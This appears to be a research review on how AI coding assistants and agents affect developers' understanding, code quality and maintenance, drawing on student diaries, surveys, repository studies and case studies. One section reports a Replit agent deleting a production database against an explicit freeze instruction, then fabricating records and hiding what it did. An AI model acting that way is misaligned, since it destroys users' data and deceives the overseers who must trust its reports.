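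Student diaries give a less selective picture, at least of one course. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. They spent eight weeks in small teams building an application with features such as mood tracking and step counting, and could use AI as they liked. Ahmad found four ways in which their understanding fell behind their code:

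- They accepted code that worked without knowing why. One student then needed to change it and found it hard to follow even the simplest parts of the language.
- They asked about a fragment that the assistant saw in isolation, and got an answer that didn't fit the rest of the project.
- They relied on the assistant for so long that they stopped working things out. One called it a "crutch".
- They missed its mistakes, because they lacked the knowledge that had led them to ask in the first place.

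Other students used the same tools to understand more. One rewrote generated code and made sure it was clear before using it. Ahmad doesn't count the students in each group, so the diaries don't show which behavior is typical.

Ahmad also calls the two attitudes "acceleration" and "exploration", but uses the terms differently from Barke and colleagues. For Ahmad, students who accelerate take the output with few questions, and those who explore ask for explanations and check them. Acceleration is therefore the risky attitude in Ahmad's account, while in Barke and colleagues' account it is fairly safe because the developer already knows what should come next.

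Agents could make the loss of understanding worse, as a remark in the diaries suggests. A student who pasted code from ChatGPT said it would be hard to fit into the project without understanding it. To paste the code in, the student had to find the right file and match the names and data types. An agent does all of that, so a developer can skip the last step that required some knowledge of the program.

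Pinto and colleagues' students worked this way on a one-week assignment whose rules were meant to keep them in charge. Each part of their application needed a specification before the agent built it, but the students didn't have to write it themselves. In the records, 191 of the 277 specifications have an agent as the author, only three explicitly have a person, and the rest have no declared author. Only 12% changed after work on the code began, so the students seem rarely to have revised them when they learned something new.

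The students credited themselves with a median of 50% of the ideas but 20% of the code. One compared the student to an engineer on a building site and the AI to a bricklayer. An engineer can normally explain the building, but these students had read a median of 30% of the generated code, 55% couldn't modify it without the agent, and 61% didn't know where each feature was.

About half of the students, 17 of 33, said they had chosen the main decisions in the code, while 19 didn't think they could explain any given part of it to a colleague. At least three students must be in both groups. The survey results don't show which decisions the students meant, so this overlap may not be evidence against the idea that making decisions builds understanding. For example, a student who decided that a clinic's patients could book online may regard that as the main decision, and have left the agent to work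 out what happens when two patients want the same appointment.

Students who read more of the code reported knowing it better (a correlation of 0.35), but reported knowledge was more strongly correlated with students' confidence in their own programming ability (0.60). Stronger programmers may have learned more from the same amount of reading, or confident students may have rated themselves higher on everything. The 100,000-line target makes the results even harder to apply elsewhere, because all three teams that reached it did so with generated filler. In one application of 137,733 lines, only 742 were functional.

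Latif and colleagues asked developers what they understood and also tested them halfway through each session by having them explain, repair or change part of the program. Three people who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, and three others couldn't find it. Two more had typed almost nothing but were just as fast, because their team's instruction files made the agent follow a structure they already knew.

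If that last result holds up, a developer may not need to make the structural decisions again for every program. A university team could agree once to keep all limits in one place and all emails in another, and anyone on the team would know where to look. Generated code would also be easier to understand in an established team than in a new prototype, which has no conventions to follow.

Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on authorship or shared convention, not on seniority. In their own list of participants, however, all three people who couldn't find the code were juniors, compared with only one of the five who found it quickly. With so few people, experience could explain much of the difference.

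In the survey, 93% of respondents said AI had at some point solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand. Since one such experience was enough to agree, the figure is weak evidence of how much understanding people lose. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a person can delegate heavily and still understand the result if they check and explain it, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt.

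### Disposable and lasting code

The people Li and colleagues interviewed trusted AI most for ideas, early prototypes and common screen layouts, and least for live systems, databases, payments and anything that had to fit into existing software. One product manager thought a generated screen looked fine but wouldn't release it to a big audience because it hadn't been through "any real security checks or code reviews".

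Developers had practical reasons for distinguishing prototypes from production code. Prototypes that ran on one computer failed when people moved them to a server. One founder said the screens might look right, but the database connection almost always broke. Generated projects also accumulated unneeded code, so trouble tended to start after the first usable version, when a team wanted precise changes.

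Most respondents seem to decide how much to trust code by its current purpose. That works for Microsoft developers who build prototypes only to explain an idea to another team and never intend to ship them. It works less well for the enrolment page that a university adopts in March, because the developer who accepted its code in January had good reason to expect it to be thrown away. Cost can add to the problem. One junior developer kept output he doubted because he didn't want to waste the tokens he had paid for (the units of text that AI companies charge by). He planned to fix any faults later.

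Developers have also begun using assistants more in production since 2025. By August 2026, one Microsoft developer said that AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code, with people acting as "a protective layer". Another reported taking what would have been a year-long project from plan to production release in two months. These are individual answers from a company that sells AI tools, but they make it hard to claim that developers refuse to use generated code in production. Developers still say they are responsible for that code.

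That responsibility is hard to exercise without understanding the code. Choudhuri and colleagues call a developer who keeps approving work they can no longer follow a "hollow orchestrator". One respondent saw domain knowledge as the main defence against AI's mistakes, and worried about missing more of them as that knowledge became outdated.

### Where reports and measurements disagree

Of the 57 people Vukovic and colleagues surveyed, 44 said AI made them at least 25% more productive and 26 said at least 50%. The trial at Google measured a time saving of about 21%, and METR's developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Differences in work and tools could explain some of the variation in these results, but self-reports of speed are clearly unreliable. They also make up a good part of the literature. In Siddeeq and colleagues' review, 109 of the 159 sources that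 deal with outcomes report on productivity, and 22 of those only assert an effect.

Developers' reports about understanding also conflict with the experiments. In 35% of the Microsoft answers, developers said AI helped them understand or learn things faster. One said they could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. Yet graduate students who added features to an unfamiliar application understood it no better with Copilot than without it, and programmers who learned a new library with AI scored lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI.

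Both could be true, because many of the Microsoft developers used AI to find and explain things before they changed anything, whereas the participants in those experiments could have it write the change. It also takes less knowledge to start work on a program than to predict what will break. A developer who learns in half an hour which file handles enrolment has saved days of searching, but may still not know why the lock is there. Researchers could check by testing these developers' comprehension after the 30 minutes and again after their first change.

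People may not remember accurately what they wrote. Pinto and colleagues' course required students to label each code change to show whether a student had helped write it, but they often left the label out. Of the 15 students with usable labels, 11 had never declared any handwritten code, yet they credited themselves with a median of 20% of the program. The labels were crude, and some students may have counted their ideas or prompts as writing. Still, a manager who asks developers how much of a system they wrote, or how well they know it, should probably also ask them to find something in it.

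## Generated code after release

Public repositories keep a dated record of every change, so researchers don't have to rely on developers' memories, which can be wrong, of how much of a program they wrote. Researchers have used these records to follow generated code for up to a year after developers accepted it. In one large group of projects, adopting Cursor led to a temporary increase in new code and a lasting increase in complexity. In other projects, agents' code lasted about as long as human code, though it may have needed more bug fixes. Researchers cannot tell from these records whether anybody understood the code. A few well-known cases show how missing decisions can do harm, but not how often this happens.

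### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor by March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the settings files that Cursor users can add to a repository. They compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such files, used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They measured how much each group changed over the same period. If a measure rose by 40% in the Cursor projects and 10% in the others, for example, only the difference would count towards Cursor's effect.

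In the first month, the Cursor projects added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as expected. After two months, no clear gain remained. Averaged over the whole period, they added 28.6% more lines, with no clear change in the number of commits (saved sets of changes). The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose 30.3%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose 41.6%.

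Larger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity. In a second analysis, He and colleagues adjusted for each project's size and growth. Cursor then had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Most of the increase in warnings and complexity therefore seems to have come from having more code, and a smaller part from code that was more complicated than usual.

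Greater complexity seemed to slow projects down later, but it probably can't explain why the gain disappeared so fast. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Output did stay higher in months when people were still editing Cursor's settings, although those months may have been busier anyway.

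The early speed and later slowdown could have occurred because teams understood their code less and less, or because they lost interest in a new tool. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and the data end in August 2025, so the results may not apply to larger projects or newer tools. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI assistants, so the study measures the effect of Cursor relative to ordinary practice at the time, rather than to working without AI.

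### How long agents' code lasts

If developers accept poor code without noticing, they might soon have to replace it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tested this on 648,959 lines that agents and people added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the human lines, with each pull request weighted equally. Agents' code was evidently not short-lived, at least in projects that had reviewed and merged it.

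Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that the result depends partly on how researchers count. About a third of the human lines in these projects were copied third-party code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Updating a copied library can change all of its lines at once. When the researchers included such code and counted every line equally, the share of human lines that had changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, although developers had not rewritten their own code any more often.

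Rahman and colleagues analysed the same code in 88 ways. Half of these analyses covered agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. In 24 of the 44, the agents' code lasted longer than human code, in 19 there was no clear difference, and in one the agents' code changed sooner. The other half covered Devin, an agent that people give whole tasks to. In 40 of those 44, there was no clear difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and comparisons within those projects could detect only differences of about threefold or more.

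Code can also last for bad reasons. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may leave such files alone because they find them hard to understand, or because the files are little used. Code that developers are afraid to change would therefore look durable in these data.

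The reason for a change is more informative than its timing. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Lines written by agents changed at about the same rate as lines written by humans, but they received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (uncertainty range 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. The relative difference is large, but it amounts to only 13 extra lines per thousand.

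Even this difference is uncertain, because it depends on which changes researchers count as corrections. Xia and Miller used rules based mainly on file types and commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own data. Agents' code had a 32% lower rate of corrections than human code when they used simple keyword rules, but a 37% higher rate when language models chose the labels. Neither result was statistically significant. In Sawada and colleagues' files, bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to agents' files and 16.8% of commits to human files. It is plausible that agents' code needs more repair, but the evidence is far from settling the question.

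Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges went with a relative rate of change about 6% higher. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to measuring the effect of accepting code unread. But the rate covers all changes, not only repairs. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only about 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer tests or moving faster.

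### Who changes it next

If agents maintained all the code they wrote, it would matter less whether people could maintain it. The three studies that counted who made later changes to this code had different results.

| Study | Data end | What it counted | Share made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | January 2026 | Commits to agents' files | 83% |
| Rahman and colleagues | December 2025 | Commits that changed agents' lines | 88% |
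| Xia and Miller | May 2026 | Agents' lines that bug fixes changed | Just over half |

Xia and Miller chose projects where agents had been active for at least three months, and their data are more recent. Agents may have taken on more of the repairs as they improved and as teams got used to them. Counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the lower figure, because counting lines gave agents an even smaller share in Rahman and colleagues' data.

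When agents did change agent-written code in Rahman and colleagues' data, they nearly always changed their own. Devin typically returned within three days, often to continue the same piece of work. Copilot typically returned after about six weeks, more often for a new feature or an unrelated fix. Returning weeks later for new work is closer to real maintenance, and it was still rare by the end of 2025.

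So most of the changes had people's names on them, at least until recently. This supports the last step of the argument about lost understanding, that somebody eventually has to work on the code, but it doesn't show that people found the work harder. They may also have used an assistant for the repair, in which case the figures would be a poor measure of how much anyone had to understand.

### Faults that stay and code that repeats

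*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 302,600 commits that carried clear signs of AI authorship. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit and found that 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

Most of these issues were minor. About 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues and found that around one in seven was a false alarm. The study also didn't compare this code with code written by people, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer faults.

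One of its examples is an undefined variable that Devin introduced in Firecrawl, a popular open-source tool. The program failed whenever it reached that line, and 42 days passed before a maintainer fixed it. A careful reader could have noticed the fault without understanding the whole system.

Noticing repeated code depends more on knowing the rest of the program. Suppose an agent adds a second check on the limit of 30 students instead of reusing the first. Both work until the university raises the limit to 35 and a developer who doesn't know about the copy changes only one. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each pull request on how closely any new function resembled one the project already had. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and human ones 0.15. Yet in a broader set of Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' work were no more negative than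 their comments on people's work. The reviewers may not have noticed the repetition, but the tone of their comments is weak evidence of that. The repetition scores also come from a single project.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) also found that agents often fail to reuse code, in a benchmark built from real repositories. Evidence from whole projects is less consistent. A study by He and colleagues found no clear rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear and GitKraken, two companies that sell tools to developers, analyzed 623 million code changes. They found that, compared with the period before AI, duplication was up 81% and developers moved existing code to new places 70% less often.

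That analysis covers all code, and only about a quarter of the recent commits had AI help. It shows a trend during the years when assistants spread but doesn't compare generated lines with handwritten ones. Differences between developers can also skew comparisons. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background*, heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, and nine times as much code that was soon rewritten. GitClear attributes the extra output partly to which developers use AI most.

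### What the records leave out

All of these studies have to guess which code a model wrote, using traces such as an agent's account name or a line in the commit message that lists it as a co-author. A developer who pastes code from a chat or accepts a completion in an editor usually leaves no trace, so the studies count that code as human-written. Xia and Miller point out that this could hide part of any real difference between the two kinds of code. Sawada and colleagues left out Codex because its name doesn't appear on the commits it makes.

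Human work is also sometimes credited to agents. For *Will It Survive?*, one researcher checked 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset credits to agents. The agent alone had made the important changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had done the work in 6%. A study can therefore describe pull requests fairly well without being able to identify who wrote a particular line.

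The records contain even less information about how well developers understood the code. An approval without comments doesn't show how much of the code the reviewer read. A developer who rewrites a function after a week may have misunderstood it at first, or may have understood it well enough to improve it.

Researchers could fill some of this gap by asking developers about a change when they accept it, such as what would break if part of it were removed, and then following the same code for a year. If changes that developers couldn't explain needed more repairs than similar changes they could explain, that would be much better evidence than any of these studies offers.

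### A subscription service under attack

Leonel Acevedo, who had no technical background, built an online subscription service in Cursor without writing any code by hand. According to Cito and Bork, he described what he wanted, accepted the code the assistant produced and had a working service within days. As he gained paying customers, the service became slow and unreliable, and then strangers began to abuse it.

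In his post, Acevedo reported "maxed out usage on API keys, people bypassing the subscription" and unwanted entries in his database. He wrote that the trouble began when he started sharing how he had built the service.

Each complaint suggests a decision that nobody had made properly:

- **Payment.** A page can hide a paid feature from people who haven't subscribed, but anyone can send a request to the server without using the page. The server has to check the subscription itself before it does the work.
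- **Keys.** An API key is a password that lets a program use an outside service, usually at its owner's expense. If the key is in code that runs in the customer's browser, a visitor can copy it. It belongs on the server, with a limit on how much each customer can use.
- **Data.** The server also has to decide who may add or change a record. Otherwise, a stranger can write to the database as easily as a customer can.

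These explanations are inferences from the symptoms. Cito and Bork don't report that anyone inspected Acevedo's code, and an attacker could have got past a faulty server check. But the symptoms fit the same problem as an enrolment page that enforces its limit of thirty only in the student's browser. Someone using the service as an honest customer would find none of these faults.

Acevedo's case is a good example of a prototype that became a production system without anybody reconsidering its structure. It is a weaker example of lost understanding, because he couldn't have built the service by hand. Experienced programmers have also exposed keys and forgotten server checks, but they could have known to ask for the missing protection, and an assistant might well have added it if asked.

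### The deleted database

In 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database despite an explicit instruction to freeze the code. According to Cito and Bork, it also made up records and hid what it had done.

The main problem in this case was permissions. The agent could delete the data because it had access to the live database, and an instruction in a chat doesn't remove that access. A developer who understood every line of the program would still have lost the data. A separate development database, or a rule that a person must approve any deletion, would have been a better safeguard. These are also structural decisions, but a developer can make them without knowing how the rest of the code works.

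### Two systems with rules set by hand

A small team at Tampere University in Finland used assistants quite differently. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built two systems with generated code. One lets organisations teach a shared AI assistant from their documents and conversations. The other answers students' and researchers' questions from uploaded papers and cites its sources. The team had experience with whole systems and wrote down requirements for privacy, access and background work before starting.

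The assistant saved effort on routine parts, such as the code that receives requests. It was much less reliable at following rules that applied to the entire system. Some early code for the first system looked up data without checking which project it belonged to. A simplified version of this fault might look like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = 7;
```

The query finds document 7 for anyone who asks. The builders' correction amounts to adding one condition:

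```sql
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = 7 AND project_id = 3;
```

Now the query returns the document only if it belongs to project 3, the one the user is working in. A demonstration with a single project wouldn't reveal the difference, because both versions would return the same result. If there were two customers, the first version could show one customer's documents to the other.

The team also found that generated code made users wait while the system processed large uploads, so they moved that work into the background. In the second system, the generated code produced citations without checking that the cited passages matched the answer, so the team added a check.

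The builders had to decide which parts of a conversation the assistant should remember permanently and what should happen when two sources disagreed, because neither could be determined from the code. They chose to pause the update until an administrator resolved the conflict. They then tested the separation between projects by creating several organisations and trying to access one from another.

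This comes close to having people decide the structure while an assistant writes most of the code. The team knew which rules mattered and found the places where the generated code broke them. The case contrasts usefully with Acevedo's service, but the difference in experience could explain much of the contrast. Shuvo and colleagues call their systems deployable and production-oriented, but their evidence comes from development records and their own tests, not from long-term use by customers. They also didn't measure how well they knew the finished code, or how long it would have taken them to write the code themselves.

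### Generated code at AI companies

AI companies use generated code on a much larger scale. According to Xia and Miller, Google reports that AI produces 75% of its new code. A company of that size could hardly work this way if generated code were fit only for prototypes. But readers can't tell from the percentage how people review the code, how much of the design they decide, or whether they could repair the code without an agent.

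Anthropic's public repository for a C compiler is a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues found that Claude had made 3,957 commits there and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They infer from this speed that people probably didn't review the code thoroughly. The repository doesn't show whether anyone depends on the compiler.

Review at a large company doesn't catch everything either. In a Microsoft project that Liu and colleagues examined, Copilot wrote code that put a user-supplied name directly into a database query. An attacker who controlled that name might have been able to read or change other data. The project accepted the code, and several weeks passed before a maintainer who understood it well enough to remove the danger rewrote it.

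### Why these cases give no failure rate

People heard about Acevedo's service because he posted about creating it and then about the attacks. Someone whose generated booking page has worked without problems for a year has less reason to post, and so does someone whose customers' data leaked without anyone noticing. Successful teams also choose what to publish.

Suppose the press reports 20 serious failures in generated programs. If people had released 1,000 such programs, the known failure rate would be 2%. If they had released 100,000, it would be 0.02%. Unreported failures would raise either figure by an unknown amount. Even an accurate rate would have to be compared with the rate for handwritten programs of similar size and purpose, because those fail too. Cito and Bork therefore use Acevedo's account as an illustration, not as evidence of how common such problems are.

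To estimate how common such faults are, researchers could take a random sample of newly released services and test each for a few of them, such as exposed keys or payment checks that run only in the browser. They would also need to ask the makers how they built the service and how much of the code they had read. The repository studies come closer to this than the cases do, because they start from a defined set of changes. But an automatic checker counts an unused variable as an issue, and may miss a payment fault if nothing in the code shows that customers were supposed to pay.
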